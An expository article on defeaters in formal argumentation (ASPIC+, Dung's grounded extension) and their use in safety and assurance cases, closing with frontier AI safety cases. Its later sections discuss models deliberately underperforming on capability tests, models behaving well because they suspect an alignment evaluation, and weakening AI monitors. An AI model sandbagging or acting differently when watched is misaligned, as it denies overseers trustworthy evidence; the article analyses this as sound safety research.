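Defeat relates two arguments at a time. To decide which arguments to accept overall, ASPIC+ uses Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory, which depends only on which arguments defeat which, not on what they contain. The most cautious of the theory's standard sets of accepted arguments is the grounded extension. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, defines it in terms of acceptability. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S contains a defeater for each of the argument's defeaters. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

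With finitely many arguments, there is a simple way to find it:

1. Accept every argument that has no defeaters.
2. Add every argument whose defeaters all have a defeater among the arguments accepted so far.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In the Holland Park example, the axioms are what we saw, what Jan said, the facts about his friendship with John, and the fact that nobody can be in both places at once. We leave out preferences, so every attack succeeds. The main arguments are as follows.

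| Argument | Drawn from | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| A1: John was in Holland Park | We saw him there | B2 |
| A2: John was in London | A1 | B2 |
| A3: John was not in Amsterdam | A1 | B2 |
| B1: John was in Amsterdam | Jan says so | A3, C |
| B2: John was not in Holland Park | B1 | A3, C |
| C: The rule about witnesses does not apply to Jan | Jan is a suspect's friend | None |

B2 defeats A2 and A3 because both contain A1, and A3 defeats B2 because B2 contains B1.

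Before we learn about Jan's motive, C is missing. Every argument except the axioms has a defeater, so step 1 accepts only the axioms. None of them defeats B2 or A3, so step 2 adds nothing. So we are not justified in believing either that John was in London or that he was in Amsterdam.

Once we add C, step 1 accepts it too. C defeats B2, which was the only defeater of A1, A2 and A3, so step 2 adds all three. B1 and B2 are still not accepted because nothing defeats C. "John was in London" is now justified, although C gives no reason to think that he was there. The result is the same if A1 is a bare premise, except that B2 then undermines it.

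Dung's theory also has less cautious definitions. Before C appears, his preferred semantics gives two acceptable sets of arguments, one placing John in London and the other in Amsterdam. The grounded extension is closer to Pollock's first published system, from 1987, and Dung proved that the two agree whenever no argument defeats itself.

In the fully formal version of the story, Modgil and Prakken add a second undercutter. The person who saw John is now a witness called Bob, who has since seen John's picture in newspaper reports of the robbery. Seeing the picture may have distorted his memory, which undercuts the step from what he remembers to what he saw. Neither witness's argument survives, so we have no justified belief about where John was.

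### Critical questions

The three attacks also help to organize argument schemes, a method from the study of everyday argument. Douglas Walton and others have catalogued these schemes, which are common patterns of non-deductive reasoning, each with a list of critical questions for testing it. In ASPIC+ a scheme becomes a defeasible rule, and its questions point to possible counterarguments. For example, someone might argue from expert testimony that most penguins cannot fly because Bob, an ornithologist, says so.

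- "Is Bob really an ornithologist?" and "Did he really say that?" point to underminers.
- "Is Bob trustworthy?" points to an undercutter.
- "Do other ornithologists disagree?" points to a rebutter.

A question becomes an attack only when someone backs an unfavourable answer with an argument. The type of attack also depends on which premises the scheme states. In Pollock's swan example, Simon's remark that Herbert is incompetent undercut the inference from Herbert's testimony. If the argument had included the premise that Herbert is a competent ornithologist, the same remark would have undermined it.

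### Whether undercutting is an attack on a hidden premise

This suggests that any undercutter would become an underminer if people stated all their premises. Some researchers, including Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter, model argument entirely in deductive logic, where arguments can be attacked only on their premises. They would add a premise such as "conditions are normal" to Jan's testimony and make the step to "John was in Amsterdam" strict. His motive for lying would then be a reason to reject the added premise. The advantage is that deductive logic is already well understood.

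Modgil and Prakken first reply that people do jump to conclusions their premises don't guarantee, and that a model of argument should reflect this. Their more substantial objection is that contraposition, the step from "if P then Q" to "if not Q then not P", is valid in classical logic but fails for rules of thumb. Suppose a town has 100 men, 20 of them with beards, and 100 women, none with beards. Men there usually have no beard, but it doesn't follow that people with beards are usually not men. Adding "if conditions are normal" to the rule doesn't help, because the longer rule still has a contrapositive.

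The same problem appears when Tweety looks like a penguin. Penguins are abnormal birds with respect to flying, so in classical logic the assumption that Tweety is a normal bird implies that Tweety is not a penguin and that something was wrong with the observation. Nobody would ordinarily argue like this. The modeller can block the argument by ranking "the observation was normal" above "Tweety is a normal bird", but critics call this ad hoc because no general principle supports the ranking. With defeasible rules, the argument never arises. The fact that Tweety is a penguin undercuts the rule that birds fly, and "Tweety cannot fly" is justified however the rules are ranked.

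This is a good objection to using classical logic, but premise attacks don't require classical logic. Assumption-based argumentation, a rival framework, also allows attacks only on premises, and it lets users choose rules without contrapositives. Modgil and Prakken describe a case where this causes a different problem. One assumption strictly implies p and another implies not-p. Without contrapositives, neither argument attacks the other, so a reasoner accepts both p and not-p. Adding the contrapositives restores consistency, but for rules of thumb it also brings back the problem with the beards.

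Modgil and Prakken point out that undermining can also be eliminated by writing a disputable fact as a defeasible rule with no premises, so that an attack on the fact counts as rebutting. The number of kinds of attack therefore depends partly on how one writes arguments down. Keeping undercutting separate lets people reject an inference without rejecting anything the other side has asserted.

The dispute has also left the terminology inconsistent, as several authors use "undercut" for an attack on a premise. In *Measuring Inconsistency in Argument Graphs* (2017), an undercut is an argument whose claim negates some of the other argument's premises. *Well-Founded Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* uses the word for an attack that invalidates an assumption. Both uses are closer to what ASPIC+ calls undermining.

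### Whether three attacks are enough

The case for exactly three kinds of attack is that an argument consists only of premises, inference steps and conclusions. *Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020), an article in the Slovak journal *Filozofia*, contends that Pollock's two defeaters leave out important kinds of criticism, including counterexamples to deductive arguments. It argues that either Pollock's theory covers only a limited range of arguments, or "defeasible" has to include deductive arguments too, in which case there may be no non-defeasible arguments.

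Undermining partly addresses this complaint, since it allows attacks on the premises of a deductive argument, but it doesn't cover the objection that a supposedly deductive argument is invalid. Suppose someone argues that all penguins are birds, so all birds are penguins. A critic can show that this form of argument is invalid by pointing to a sparrow, but can't undercut the step in ASPIC+ if the user has listed it as a strict rule. The critic is objecting to the list of rules, which the user chose before the argument began.

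Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, provide some evidence about whether the distinctions match the way people reason. They tested whether people see attacks as running one way or both ways. In ASPIC+, undercutting attacks normally run one way, while rebutting and undermining attacks run both ways when neither argument is stronger, as in the conflict between Jan's testimony and what we saw.

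Twenty-seven students at the University of Luxembourg each judged 50 pairs of short arguments, marking each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. The researchers counted a one-way attack if a student accepted one argument and rejected the other, and a two-way attack if the student was undecided about both. Fourteen experts in formal argumentation saw 17 larger sets of arguments and marked the attacks directly. The table gives the share of judgments that matched the ASPIC+ prediction.

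| Kind of conflict | Prediction | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting, neither side stronger | Two-way | 65% | 86% |
| Undermining a premise | Two-way | 69% | 52% |
| Undercutting trust in a source | One-way | 77% | 65% |
| Denying a stated generalization | One-way | 81% | 86% |
| Rebutting with more recent research | One-way | 56% | 36% |

The result for generalizations is relevant to the dispute about hidden premises. One argument in the study relied on the statement that reindeer generally have antlers, and the reply was that this is wrong because females generally don't. The reply undermines the statement if it is a premise, which should make the conflict two-way, but undercuts it if it is a rule, which should make the attack one-way. Most judgments were that the attack was one-way, even though the generalization was stated explicitly, like any other premise.

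The experts were more divided about undermining. One pair of arguments was "Cody is a bird, so Cody flies" and "Cody is a rabbit, so Cody is not a bird". In ASPIC+, the premise that Cody is a bird attacks the second argument in return. But in 42% of their judgments on such pairs, the experts saw only a one-way attack on the first argument, as assumption-based argumentation predicts. Most experts also did not treat a study as stronger just because it was more recent.

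Cramer and Guillaume conclude that the results broadly support ASPIC+ but that its distinctions are too coarse to explain all the differences. The student results are harder to interpret than the expert ones because a student who rejects one argument and accepts the other may think either that the rejected argument doesn't attack back or that its attack is too weak to succeed.

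## Using defeaters to challenge safety and assurance cases

Regulators often require an assurance case before a safety-critical system, such as a medical device or a self-driving car, goes into use. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. A safety case is an assurance case for safety. Its top claim might be that the system is safe. Narrower claims, such as that the designers have eliminated hazards A and B, support the top claim, and evidence such as test results supports the narrower claims. Critics can dispute the evidence, a claim or an inference, as they can in ASPIC+.

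Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, developed a method that uses defeaters to judge how much confidence a case deserves. They took rebutting and undercutting from Pollock and undermining from Prakken. One of their examples is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If Harry renounced his citizenship, that is a rebutter. If he was born in London, that is an underminer. If his parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, that is an undercutter, because being born there would not have made him British, though he could still have become a citizen later by living in the United Kingdom.

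In this method, a rebutter makes the claim certainly false, as renouncing citizenship does, whereas Pollock's rebutters only give a reason to deny it. If a friend of Harry's says that Harry isn't British, Pollock would call that a rebutter, but Goodenough and colleagues could count it only as evidence that a rebutter, such as renunciation, is true. They also use "defeater" for a possibility that someone has thought of and may not yet have ruled out, while Pollock's defeaters are things a person has learned. Pollock's reasoner can hold a belief until a defeater turns up, but an engineer has to look for defeaters and eliminate them.

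### A program with four blocks

Their main example is a program made of four blocks of code. The question is whether it contains an egregious error, which they define as one that makes the program fail every time the faulty code runs. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds. The argument has two steps, first from this test to the claim that no block contains an egregious error, and then to the claim that the program contains none. The table lists the doubts about the first step.

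| Kind | Doubts | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | There is an egregious error in block 1, in block 2, in block 3 or in block 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Undermining | The method for judging success is unreliable; the results come from another version of the program; the test did not run the blocks it was supposed to run | 0 of 3 |
| Undercutting | The rule linking successful runs to the absence of errors might fail | 1 of 1 |

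The successful test removes the doubts about blocks 1, 2 and 4, but nobody has yet run block 3 or checked the three underminers. The undercutter challenges the rule that if every block has run successfully at least once, no block contains an egregious error. It is easy to remove because the rule follows from the definition of an egregious error.

A more serious undercutter affects the next step, the inference from the blocks to the whole program. If the engineers overlooked a fifth block, the program could be faulty even if all four known blocks are free of errors. But the overlooked block might also be free of errors, so this doubt is no reason to think the program has an error.

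### What the score means

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by how many of the listed doubts have been removed. The score is 3/4 for the rebutters alone and 4/8 for all the doubts in the table. With the possible fifth block added, the score for the claim about the whole program is 4/9. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed testing a theory by eliminating the reasons it might be false. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later developed it into what he called Baconian probability.

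Despite the name, a score of 3/4 means that three of four doubts have been removed, not that the blocks have a 75% chance of being free of errors. Suppose each block independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an egregious error. Before any test, the chance that all four are clean is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. After the test, only block 3 is in doubt, so the chance rises to 0.999 while the score rises from 0/4 to 3/4. A score of 0/4 means that nobody has removed any doubts yet, not that the claim has been shown to be false. A score of 2/4 cannot be reduced to 1/2, because 2/4 leaves two doubts and 1/2 would leave only one.

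Engineers who want a probability can put it in the claim, for example "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then count the doubts about that claim. However, if 15,000 successful test runs are enough to remove a doubt, another 15,000 don't change the count, although they would normally make a failure look less likely.

### Missing doubts and unequal doubts

A perfect score covers only the doubts that somebody listed. Goodenough and colleagues reply that the same is true of hazard analysis, the standard search for ways a system could cause harm, and that engineers can only list as many doubts as is reasonable and practicable. That is a fair reply, but a careless team that lists few doubts can still get the same perfect score as a careful team that lists many.

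Counting also treats every doubt as equally important. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that some defeaters are more likely than others but leave weighting them to later work. Without weights, a team could easily inflate its score from 4/8 to 14/18 by raising ten trivial doubts and eliminating them all, even though the four doubts that mattered would remain.

The score also depends on how engineers divide up the argument. The program has two paths from start to finish, and the test followed one of them. If the argument is about paths instead of blocks, the same evidence gives the rebutters a score of 1/2 instead of 3/4. Goodenough and colleagues respond that people should not compare scores from different arguments, and that one doubt remains either way. This makes the list of remaining doubts more useful than the fraction.

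Sometimes a doubt turns out to be justified. If a test shows that a system fails at low temperatures, engineers can fix the system or narrow the claim to say that it works reliably above freezing. The failed test then no longer counts against the claim.

### Assurance 2.0

Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed their approach into eliminative argumentation, in which engineers start from the claim that a system is unsafe and try to refute every reason to believe it. Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, normally starts with a positive argument for safety and uses defeaters to test it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how defeaters work in this method.

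Every step from one claim to another should be deductive. If the narrower claims strongly suggest the broader one but don't guarantee it, engineers should add the missing information, or record the gap as a remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. In the program example, they would add the claim that the list of blocks is complete. Anyone who suspects a fifth block would then be attacking that claim, so the undercutter becomes an attack on a premise. Critics can also challenge a deductive step directly if they think it is invalid, which ASPIC+ does not allow for strict rules.

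Undercutting therefore applies mainly to the step from evidence to claim. To judge that step, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure, from the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

log [Pr(evidence | claim) / Pr(evidence | not claim)].

In the red wall example, the ratio was 19 in ordinary light and 1 under the red light. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the undercutter reduced the measure to zero. Evidence does not support a claim when the measure is near zero, and counts against it when the measure is strongly negative.

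Each claim in Assurance 2.0 is true, false or unsupported. A defeater normally makes the claim it targets unsupported as soon as someone raises it, even if they give no argument for it. The claim stays unsupported until someone refutes the defeater, revises the case or accepts the doubt as a remaining risk. Even a confirmed defeater usually doesn't make the claim false, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The exception is an "exact" defeater, which states the opposite of the claim.

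Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with an electrician who has installed a light. The argument is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, and that nothing else matters. A critic objects that one of them might soon fail. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED answers the objection for the bulb but not for the switch or the wiring. The claim that the light is satisfactory is therefore unsupported, even though the light is on. The remedy is to revise the case to cover how long the light should last.

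Under these rules a team can't improve its case by listing trivial doubts, because the case remains open until someone has dealt with each one. But a frivolous objection can therefore hold up a good case. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this because they expect defeaters to be active only while people are developing or reviewing the case. They also want developers to raise doubts about their own work, to guard against looking only for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

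### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases into the company's process, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

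One common argument is that a model failed its developer's dangerous-capability tests, so it lacks the capability. All three kinds of attack apply to it:

- **Undermining:** The model did not really fail. For example, the grading software rejected correct answers, or the testers used an older version of the model.
- **Undercutting:** The model failed, but a capable model might have failed too. The testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools, or it may have deliberately performed badly.
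- **Rebutting:** Another team gets the model to carry out the dangerous task.

Developers can answer an underminer by checking the results and an undercutter by running better tests, but if a rebutter holds up, they have to give up the claim. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that, after further evaluations, the company believed its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Nobody could then argue that Astra was safe because it lacked this ability, so the case for releasing it had to rest on safeguards instead.

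Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used Assurance 2.0 to study an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They estimated confidence in a small fragment of the case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part. They got this result both by multiplying the seven confidence levels, which gives about 0.95, and by adding the seven doubts of 0.7% each, which gives about 5%.

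A complete safety case would have many more parts. With 100 parts at 99.3% confidence each, multiplying gives about 50% confidence overall, and adding up the doubts leaves 30%. Pollock's weakest link principle would keep confidence at 99.3%, which seems too generous here because every extra part is another way for the argument to fail.

Barrett and colleagues caution that their result assumes the parts of an argument are independent and all necessary. Several separate arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence. But Goodenough and colleagues cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that a second argument can in theory reduce confidence if it casts doubt on part of the first.

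Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach 99.3% confidence in judgments about uncertain future events, but they still recommend making the estimates because doing so can improve the case. They also suggest prioritising defeaters by how likely each is to be confirmed, how much damage it would do to the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. This partly solves the problem of unequal doubts.

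### Models that suspect a test

Safety cases can also rely on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The argument is that the model behaved well in the tests, so it will behave well in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

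This undercuts the argument, because a model with bad aims would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. It is not a rebutter, because a model with good aims could recognize a test just as easily. On its own, the 96% figure gives us no reason to expect the model to behave badly.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose we start with 50% confidence that a model is trustworthy. Suppose also that a trustworthy model passes a test 95% of the time, while an untrustworthy model passes 95% of the time if it suspects a test and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If models never suspect a test, a pass raises our confidence to 83%. If they suspect one in 96% of cases, an untrustworthy model passes about 92% of the time, and a pass raises our confidence only to 51%.

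This is close to a worst case. A model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and the 96% figure does not measure how often the thought changed the model's behaviour. Developers could defeat the undercutter by showing that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. But at a rate of 96%, they would have only about 40 cases without suspicion in every 1,000 to compare with the rest.

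Arguments that rely on monitoring have a similar weakness. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, and if the monitor raises no alarm, they may conclude that the agent did nothing harmful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. As these properties weaken, the absence of an alarm becomes weaker evidence of harmless behaviour.

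### Defeaters in practice

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) write in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* that flawed assurance cases can make people overconfident, and that this has contributed to several aviation incidents. To help reviewers find the flaws, they collected defeaters from published cases. They searched 20 years of literature and included their own work on small drones, but found only six safety arguments, from ten papers. Two of the researchers independently labelled the defeaters, and the team arranged them into seven categories: logical fallacies, operating context, validity of evidence, requirements, system structure, adversaries and uncertainty.

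These categories mostly describe where a problem comes from, while rebutting, undercutting and undermining describe how it affects the argument. A single category can contain more than one kind of attack. For example, a safety case might claim that a drone's battery is adequate for its mission. The battery might come loose in flight, which would rebut the claim, or a misconfigured monitor might give false readings, which would undercut the inference from the readings. The taxonomy puts both under operating context. It may help reviewers think of problems, but they would still have to work out how each one affects the argument.

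In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and designed a form, the defeater card, for engineers to record what a defeater is, why it matters, who found it, when and where it arises, and how to deal with it. They tried the form on a drone and a DNA circuit and published 12 more cards from seven systems.

The drone card concerns the claim that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft and other hazards. The safety case relied on the assumption that combining several sensors would make detection more reliable, but when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. This problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. It rebuts the claim because the drone sometimes missed obstacles. It also undercuts any inference from the system's confidence score, which no longer reliably indicated whether the system had detected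 everything.

The researchers also warn about "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out or misclassifies serious doubts, or concentrates on minor ones, to make its case look stronger. The cards make this easier for a reviewer to spot because they record why the team raised or dismissed each doubt, but they can't reveal a doubt the team never wrote down.

Language models can help look for doubts missing from an assurance case. Gohar's team tested this in 2024 with a system called CoDefeater, and Viger and colleagues studied it separately the same year. In their taxonomy, Gohar and colleagues called the approach promising, but said it covered only some types of defeater, the models sometimes hallucinated, and people still had to check the results. Language models have improved a lot since those studies, so some of these limits may no longer apply.

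Neither the taxonomy nor *Defeater Cards* measures whether sorting doubts by kind exposes more faults, and both leave user studies to future work. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in an assurance case, giving only half of the reviewers the list of kinds of doubt, and comparing how many faults each group finds.
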